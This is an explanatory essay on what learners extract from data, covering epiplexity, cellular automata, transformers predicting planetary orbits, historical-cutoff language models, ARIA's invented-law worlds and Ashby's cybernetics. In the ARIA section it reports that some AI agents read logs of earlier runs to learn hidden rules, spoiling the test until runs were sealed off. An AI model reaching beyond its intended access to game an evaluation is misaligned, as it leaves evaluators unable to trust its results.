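A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. (A program is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length.) If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy in the ordinary sense, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds. It also has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce it. Yet a learner that can only run fast programs and doesn't know the seed can't distinguish the output from a million random bits.

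Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity gets this case right. If the output is n bits long and a fast program can tell it from coin flips with an advantage of at most ε, then for any fast learner

time-bounded entropy ≥ n − 2 − nε

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant and ε becomes negligible as the seed gets longer.

The proof starts with a fast program P that can record certain strings in at least t fewer bits than the usual n. P must give each of these strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the probability for the generator's output were higher than this by more than ε, P would provide a fast way to tell the output from truly random strings, which the definition of the generator rules out. So P saves at least t bits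 on the output with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding this up for every t from 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits.

The limit on epiplexity follows from this. The coin-flip program can encode any string in n bits plus its own short length, so the best program's total can't be larger. Nearly n of those bits describe noise, so almost none are left to describe structure.

The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which depends on the existence of one-way functions. A fast program can compute a one-way function, but no fast program can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Much of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

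If they do exist, a learner can learn as little from a simple, fully deterministic rule as from static. The formula behind the video game's door was too weak for this, since three codes were enough to reveal it. With a strong generator, the codes on the wall would still determine the next one, but no fast learner could predict it.

The theory is less informative about good teachers. Under the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which they acknowledge is a very modest amount of structure. The evidence that simple programs can teach a great deal comes from experiments.

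### Measuring epiplexity with a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. During training, a network predicts each new token before it learns from it. (A token is one of the small units, such as a character or part of a word, in which a model reads its data.) The network's loss is the number of bits it would take to record the token using that prediction. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level:

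epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss of the network at step i − loss of the final network on the same data)

Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there. The area between the loss curve and its final level is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000, or 2.5 million bits. On static, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On a string that alternates between 0 and 1, the loss reaches zero so quickly that the area is tiny.

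If two people train identical networks side by side, one could send the other the training data using a number of bits equal to the sum of the training losses. Both would then have the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to send the same data using the final network leaves roughly the number of bits that went into the network.

The argument is not rigorous, so the team also used a stricter method. A student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, and each step requires more bits the further the student's predictions are from the teacher's. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree about which datasets have more epiplexity. With both methods, the team looked for the network size and amount of training that give the smallest two-part total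 for a given amount of computing.

A large area can also mean that a network was slow to learn something simple. Trying many sizes and settings makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. So the estimates measure what current networks extract from data, which may differ from what the best possible program would extract.

### Three rules of equal length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule turns every cell on or off according to whether that cell and the two beside it were on. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers to predict from a given row how it would look 48 steps later.

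| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbor is on | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbor is on | Medium | High |

After 48 steps, rule 15 has moved the whole row 48 places to the right, and the networks learned this almost at once. On rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computing power increased.

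The classical measures cannot explain this difference. All three rules are eight bits long and take the same number of steps, and in each case the starting row completely determines the answer. Rules 30 and 54 look alike when written out in words. So the length of a world's rules is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can get from watching it.

The number of steps also matters. In another experiment, the networks learned to run rule 30 forward for eight steps perfectly, but they did much worse at working out the starting row from the result. Rule 30 is therefore hard to learn from only when it runs for enough steps or when the learner has to work backwards.

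### Gliders and shortcuts

In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that aren't written into them. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. A program could find where a lone glider will be after 400 steps on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares by updating every cell 400 times, which is 400 million updates. A learner that has learned how gliders move can instead calculate that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal.

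The shortcut saves time but makes the program longer, because the program has to recognize gliders and other objects, store their speeds and predict what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent if a slow and a fast learner need about equally long programs to predict one step, but the slow learner needs a longer and longer program to predict many steps as the system grows. They use the Game of Life as an illustration, but they have not proved that it meets this definition or measured its epiplexity.

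They did test the idea on rule 54, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, predicting directly gave the smaller two-part total, and its epiplexity rose with more computing power. Past a certain point, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the short rule itself and were applying it repeatedly, while the others had been collecting shortcuts.

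So a learner with limited computing power can acquire concepts that aren't in the program that generates its world. But in this experiment, epiplexity was highest just before a network found the actual rule. A high value can therefore mean the learner hasn't yet found the simplest explanation, although Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare for natural data.

### Working backwards

A learner may also need skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues borrow the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. The story's writer may have chosen the murderer first and invented clues to fit, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

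To test this, the team generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables. Each table gave the probability that any of eight symbols would follow any other. The network received the table with the probabilities for some symbols missing, followed by the sequence. The generating program only had to look up probabilities and draw symbols. The network learned to look up the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which earlier in the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the network received part of the table than when it received all or none of it, because only a partial table required both methods.

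Even the order of the data can matter. The team trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder. The harder order led to worse predictions in training but higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, models that had learned from the harder order were about as good at chess puzzles as those that had learned from the easier one, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

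### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information.

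For larger datasets, they used scaling laws, which are formulas that other researchers have fitted to the losses of many networks. If loss falls with the number of training tokens D as (D/D₀)^−β, then with unlimited computing the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of N tokens approaches

β/(1−β) × D₀^β × N^(1−β)

With the constants in the paper, a trillion tokens of text come to about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, compared with about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens from 32-by-32-pixel images.

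The team thinks this helps explain why training on text has given models broader abilities than training on images. That may be right, but the images were tiny and the networks read them pixel by pixel. When another program first converts patches of an image into a smaller set of symbols, the formula gives about 14 billion bits, nearly triple the earlier estimate. The comparison therefore reflects current ways of learning from images more than how much there is to learn from them.

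### Learning from worlds without words

Before anyone had defined epiplexity, Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) whether training on simple automata could prepare a network for other tasks. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on one automaton rule each. They then froze all but the input and output layers and trained those layers on two kinds of visual puzzle and on predicting chess moves.

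Models trained on more complex patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Models trained on rules that produced uniform or repeating patterns did worse on average, and so did those trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, and suggested that the worst chaotic rules might be too random to predict. That explanation is incomplete, because three cells always determine each cell's next state, so a single step is never random.

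Models trained on complex rules also attended more to earlier rows, even though the current row is enough to predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues think these models were learning more elaborate solutions that were useful in other tasks. They also conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. The results are far from showing that, since nearly all the models eventually mastered the puzzles and differed in how quickly they did so.

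Later experiments used automata to prepare models for language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated patterns on a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each with ten possible states. Every sequence used a new small, random neural network as its rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the pattern so far. After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the model went on to ordinary training on text, mathematics or code.

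The preparation reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 4% to 6% in most of the tests. A 6% reduction is equivalent to about 0.09 bits per token. Prepared models also reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times as fast. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

More surprisingly, the automata were better preparation than almost ten times as much text (1.6 billion tokens). This doesn't mean that automata teach language better than text does. All the models were trained on billions of tokens of text afterwards, so preparing with text mostly gave them more of the same kind of data.

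Nobody used English to make the automata, so by the data processing inequality they could not have contained any information about English. They provided something closer to an inductive bias. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit depended most on the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The prepared networks had 22 times as many components that detect earlier occurrences of the current pattern as networks with random starting weights. Finding an earlier pattern and continuing it is useful both for inferring a rule from a grid and for reading a sentence.

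The best level of complexity depended on what the model was trained on next. The team measured complexity by how far a file compressor could shrink the patterns. Models later trained on web text benefited most from patterns that still took up more than half their original size, and models later trained on code benefited most from patterns that shrank to between 30% and 40%. These levels roughly matched the data that followed, since the web text compressed to 60% to 70% of its original size and the code to 32%. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 98 billion tokens, far less than leading language models, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last at that scale.

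Other simple sources of data have had similar effects. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), small language models first practiced operations on lists of symbols. Removing duplicates and merging lists helped them with both language and code, but sorting helped only with language. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists stranger cases, including image models that improved after training on formal languages and language models that improved after training on music. Training on text generated by language models carries its own risk, called model collapse.

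### Can epiplexity pick out good data?

If epiplexity measures what makes data useful, it should predict which of these artificial sources will help most. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested this on programs that generate training data, some found by automated search. It estimated the epiplexity of each program's output with a very small network, then compared that estimate with how well models predicted Wikipedia text after training on the output and then briefly on text. Models trained on output with higher epiplexity tended to predict the text better (the rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity was −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data, which measures how random the data looked, had almost no relation to later performance (a correlation of −0.08).

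Epiplexity was far more informative than entropy, but it was more reliable for comparing very different sources than for comparing programs within a single search. In two of three searches, a program from an early round had higher epiplexity than the final program, although the final program was the better teacher.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained more on whichever kinds of text it was currently learning fastest. This gave higher epiplexity and better results on later tasks than sampling evenly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses an approximation of epiplexity to choose and generate training data. It reports better performance on unfamiliar data than leading selection methods, but it tested only small models and does not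 prove that raising the approximation raises epiplexity itself. Approximations that need less compute would help, since according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026) existing estimates do not give a network a low-compute signal to learn from at each training step.

The most direct published criticism is *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026). In its controlled setup, a score similar to epiplexity ranks one dataset above another, but models trained on the lower-ranked dataset do better on a later task. This result counts against using such scores alone to explain why one dataset prepares a model better than another, but it does not contradict the theory, because the score only approximates epiplexity.

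Finzi and colleagues said that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, and that this structure may not be relevant to a particular task. For example, they measured more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, but anyone who wanted a model to play chess would still do better to start with the chess games.

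## When a model misses the deeper law, is the data or the learner at fault?

A model can learn from data that fully obey a law and still miss the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict the positions of planets, as Kepler could, also learns about Newton's gravitational force.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

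The team used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions became very accurate, even for solar systems outside its training data. The squared error of its forecasts one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from guessing that a planet would stay where it was.

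Next, the researchers gave the network the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. They fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further, to predict the force at the other points. Its predictions were poor. They then repeated the test on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to see what law the predictions followed. Newton's law is

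F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one sample of predictions, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. They probably read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns some formula even when the numbers follow no simple law. But the network's predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law.

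One reason to suspect the data is that a planet's mass, m₂, has almost no effect on its own orbit (a pebble in the Earth's place would also take a year to go round the Sun). The planet's positions therefore do not reveal m₂, and nobody can calculate the force without it. The team allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle because F × r² stays the same along an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. This time the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

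Three language models from 2025 did little better, although they had surely read about Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor, even though they could have used Newton's law to calculate the values. In the example prompt, the force times the squared distance is about 0.0212 at both of the first two labelled points, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing force.

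### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity. The team's more general test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalizes from only a few examples of a new task. If the network has learned what state the world is in, it should treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same state.

The simplest case is an agent that moves along a line of five positions, starting from position 1. The network sees only the moves, such as R for right and L for left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe works as follows:

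1. Give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Pick 100 sequences and label each one according to the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples and have it predict the labels of new sequences.
4. Do this 100 times, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network.
5. Compare the predictions for many pairs of sequences, across all the copies.

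Two scores come out of the comparison:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same position)

distinguishing state = P(different predictions | different positions)

A network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second, so both are needed to show that a network is using the position. The team rescaled the results so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

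The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though every move it ranked highest was legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both trained on the same kind of sequences, so the difference comes from the learner.

In the board game Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same moves. The training task seems partly responsible, since a network can often predict the next move well just from which moves are legal. The network had still learned something useful about the board. After further training to say which color had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier Othello training.

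Orbits have a continuous state, made up of masses, relative positions and velocities, so the team used simple functions of the state instead of 0 and 1. They compared the network with a reference model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### From Kepler to Newton

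*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to three causes in how it received and used the data.

The first was the way the network read positions. Vafa's team had divided each axis, 100 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, into 7,000 cells and treated each cell as a separate token. At the start of training, the network has no way of knowing that cell 3,500 is next to cell 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and looked for the best linear readout of where each cell lies. It had an R² of 0.86, meaning that it accounted for 86% of the variation. A network with such a blurred map cannot measure distances well, and Newton's law depends on distance. In smaller experiments with simple waves, the unexplained share followed

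1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of cells and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of cells therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The rounding also hides gravity over short periods. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions misses its next position by about the width of one cell. For a planet 20 times as far from the Sun, near the middle of the simulated range, the miss is about a 400th of a cell. Over ten years, though, gravity bends that planet's path by some 340 cells, so the data does contain evidence of gravity, but only over a long stretch of the orbit.

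Liu and colleagues replaced the cells with ordinary decimal coordinates. With these coordinates, small errors built up as the network predicted one position after another, until its planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With the noise and well-chosen settings, decimal coordinates gave better forecasts than cells for every amount of data tested. Without the noise, they could do worse than cells when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa's team had preferred cells.

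Even then, the network did not find Newton's law. It found Kepler's ellipses. The third change was to let it see only the last two positions instead of the last 100:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives the acceleration a at each moment. For a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

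r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network with only two points has little data for fitting an ellipse, but it can predict well by computing the acceleration, a.

The data were therefore sufficient for learning Newton's deeper law. The same orbits led to Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how the network could use them, and the network learned Newton's when it was given fewer positions. But the data didn't favor Newton's description, because every orbit was an ellipse around a single body and Kepler's description fitted them all. The network given 100 positions even made better long forecasts than the one that computed forces, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

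A different environment might have helped. Both teams left out the planets' pull on one another. Three stars of similar mass do not move in ellipses, so a network that had learned only ellipses would make large errors in predicting their motion. Training on such systems might have led the same network to learn forces, although neither experiment tested this.

Liu and colleagues also had help that Newton did not. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they looked for force inside the network because they knew it mattered. The network never produced a formula. Their simulation was also simpler, with one planet at a time and the same strength of gravity in every system. Still, they gave the network a smaller hint than earlier work had. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's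 laws of motion into it.

### Language models that stop at a date

Newton and Einstein learned most of their physics from other people's work, so a language model trained on old books is in some ways closer to their position than a network trained on orbits. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's account of a *Nature* article, reports that Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI.

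In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a model trained on data up to 1911 could learn it from its training data. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915. To test whether a model can also come up with the starting idea, the data would have to end before 1907.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has trained models with earlier cutoffs. One has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to his page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then trained it on physics texts and trained it to explain why 19th-century physics cannot account for certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Another of his models, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about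 40 billion tokens of text, with a cutoff just before special relativity.

The pre-1900 model occasionally came close to a later idea. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop the idea, and 张 reports that it usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old books with little sign of understanding. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, one of the starting points of general relativity.

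*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Physicists knew about relativity and quantum mechanics by then, so the natural tests are later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. The team has not yet reported such a test, but it did test versions of the model on Python, a programming language invented about 60 years after the cutoff. The team gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, given a function that shifts every letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

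### Why a model of the past might fail

The small size of these models is enough to explain most of their failures. Hla's pre-1900 model had fewer than seven tokens of text per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. A modern model of that size would be unlikely to invent new physics either. Levine and colleagues check for this with a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of computing but trained on web text. If both models fail at a task, the age of the text is probably not the reason. In standard tests, their 1930 model was close to its twin in basic language and arithmetic but knew fewer facts. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

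Part of the remaining gap may come from poor machine transcription. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Here the data is at fault, although the printed pages contain the missing information. The team also estimates that it can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model missed the deeper law, its failure would be more informative, but it would still be far less capable than today's best models.

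Leaked text causes the opposite problem, because it can make a model look more inventive than it is. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard pre-1900 model had some later text in its data, so Hla built a stricter version. The 1930 model can produce information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after 1930. Text about a later scientific discovery could get through a filter in the same way.

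People can also leak knowledge through the questions they ask. Someone who asks a model to explain the photoelectric effect has already picked out, from thousands of odd observations, one that overturned a theory. A question about the elevator is an even bigger hint. Modern Claude models also rated the 1930 model's answers and held practice conversations with it, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training.

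A library also limits what a model can find out, however large the model is. By 1911 physicists had much of the evidence relevant to general relativity, including Mercury's orbit and the fact that different materials fall at the same rate to about one part in a billion. The evidence for light quanta before 1900 was much thinner. Max Planck published his theory of heat radiation only at the end of 1900, and Philipp Lenard did not show until 1902 that brighter light gives the electrons it ejects no more energy. Without such results, a model would have little reason to believe in light quanta. To address this, one proposed version of the test would let the AI request any experiment that was feasible at the time, and experts would supply the results.

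### Discovering invented laws by experiment

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, avoided both leaks and missing experiments by inventing the laws themselves. They wanted to test the claim that language models can only find simple variations on rules they have already read. They built five virtual worlds, based loosely on physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect. They gave each world about five rules quite unlike Earth's and kept them secret so that no model would be trained on them.

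An AI system named Albert had up to 24 hours in each world and between three and six instruments. It consisted of several copies of a language model with different jobs. One proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiments. Albert repeated this cycle until it was ready to submit a theory or ran out of time.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and four of the five in the world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all five rules of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. In each of the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some that no model found. GPT-5.5's total was therefore at most about 18 out of 25. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months of model releases.

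Rowstron and Chadha scored the models generously. They kept the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalize false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two more would score the same as one that found only the three. But memory can't easily explain the result, since nobody had written about these worlds. Everything in them was observable and the models could choose their own experiments, so the learner explains why GPT-5.5 found five rules of chemistry and Gemini found two.

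Some agents also tried to read the logs of earlier runs when they could reach them. This was a sensible way to learn the rules, but it spoiled the test, so the researchers had to seal off each run from the others. They are still unsure whether their worlds are hard enough, and they ask whether models that help build such worlds might make them too easy for other models. It is also unclear whether any hidden rule required a new concept rather than an unusual combination of familiar ones.

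### Can a language model make the leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot produce new concepts. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from existing rules. Induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising, often from very few examples. Zahavy thinks that AI is good at induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces a new theory.

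Zahavy's test case is general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, and astronomers explained the one known exception, Mercury's orbit, by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. An AI that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none left to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild the theory. Nor could it have deduced the new principles, because deduction starts from principles already known. Einstein imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration were locally the same. Zahavy argues that this depended on simulating a physical experience, which a system trained on text cannot do. He suggests learned world models in which an AI could carry out such thought experiments, for example by cutting an elevator's cable.

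He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity if it were given Einstein's physical assumptions, and that it might even notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism.

That second concession weakens his claim that there was no signal to learn from. Besides prediction errors, a language model can use contradictions in its training text. The conflict between Newtonian gravity and relativity was already in print in 1905, when Henri Poincaré was trying to reconcile them. Another clue was that Newton's theory gives every object two masses, one that resists acceleration and one that responds to gravity, without explaining why they are always equal. A theory that treats them as the same thing is simpler, so a learner biased toward short explanations would have reason to favor it even if Newton's predictions were perfect.

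Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only afterwards. Einstein's equations became more complicated before they became simple, and an AI that sought short explanations might have preferred to add the hypothetical planet Vulcan. This is a fair point about how hard the search was, and therefore about the learner's method and computing power. It does not show that the evidence was missing or that text is the wrong place to look.

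The claim that the leap needs a simulated physical experience rests largely on Einstein's recollections of how he thought. Hla's model received the elevator in words and could do little with it, which is consistent with Zahavy's view but equally consistent with the model being too small. Albert's record in ARIA's worlds counts against the broadest version of Zahavy's argument. Albert had no body or simulator, yet it proposed explanations for unfamiliar behavior and tested them, which is abduction in Peirce's sense, though it did not have to invent anything on the scale of curved spacetime.

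In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. But Mullainathan adds that, unlike Einstein, the AI mostly combined ideas already in the literature. Zahavy could reply that a person posed the question and that the axioms stayed the same.

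In physics, models now make few mistakes with the theories that people already have. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a study led by Yale researchers, who reviewed 250 answers that six standard tests had marked wrong. Only 12 contained physics errors. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%. This makes poor knowledge of physics a less likely explanation for the models' limits. It doesn't show that models can replace the theories they know, and nobody has yet seen an AI do that on the scale of relativity. Calling models "structurally incapable" is still much too strong, since the failures so far come from small models or from tests of older ones.

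Zahavy's last suggestion is easier to accept. He thinks an inventive AI may need strong beliefs about how the world should be, like Kepler's belief that the Sun belonged at the center. Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose religious belief in an orderly creation led him to look for unity among forces that seemed separate. Such beliefs are inductive biases, and they can mislead as easily as help. Kepler also believed that the five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets, and he spent years trying to make them fit.

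## Does a more varied environment produce a more general learner?

A network trained only on single planets circling a sun can predict their orbits with ellipses, so its training does little to favor learning Newton's law. More generally, training strengthens whatever does the task well, and once a simple method does it perfectly, nothing in the training favors a more capable one. On this view, the way to get a more capable learner is to give it a more demanding environment, such as one with more kinds of situation, more goals or stronger opponents.

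An environment can't teach an ability just by demanding it, since a six-year-old would learn very little from an exam in quantum mechanics. We therefore need to ask what a learner must have to cope with a varied environment, and whether training in such an environment produces it.

### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), mathematically answered part of the first question in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game with two players, a source of disturbances and a regulator. The source picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome.

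| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the regulator must produce outcome *a* every time. It can do this by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses response γ, it can still produce *a* for the first two disturbances, but the third will lead to *b* or *c*. If it has only response α, the disturbance alone will determine which of the three outcomes occurs.

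No outcome appears twice in any column of this table, so each response can turn at most one disturbance into a given outcome. A regulator with c responses can therefore bring at most c disturbances to the same outcome, and r disturbances must lead to at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually counted it in bits, which turns the division into a subtraction:

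V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The law of requisite variety implies that with three disturbances and two responses, the outcomes have a variety of at least 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits. That corresponds to 1.5 outcomes, so there must be at least two, since outcomes come in whole numbers.

The law follows from counting, so no invention can get around it. But it sets only a minimum for how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator may have plenty of responses and still choose the wrong ones. It could also satisfy the law without any understanding, by looking up the correct response to every disturbance in a long list.

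Variety also matters only if it calls for different responses. Ashby extended the law to tables in which one response gives the same outcome for up to k disturbances, and the minimum then falls by log k. A tortoise's shell works this way, because it treats bites and blows alike, whereas a fencer has to match the opponent's moves. If a video game paints its walls a new color in every level, the number of different screens grows enormously, but a player can respond to all the colors in the same way. (Engineers who train robots in simulation vary such details on purpose, so that the robot learns to ignore them.)

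### Does a good regulator need a model?

Fourteen years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They argued that controlling a system well requires building a model of it, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

In their setup, the system is in state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They call regulation successful when it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this always gives the same response to the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h.

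To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state. It could shift some probability from the outcome that is less common overall to the more common one. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. If several responses produce that outcome, the regulator can use one and drop the rest.

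Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". That is a very weak sense of the word. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping h could be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state could count as a model of the system. Conant and Ashby admitted that someone could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, but thought their own case was worth stating.

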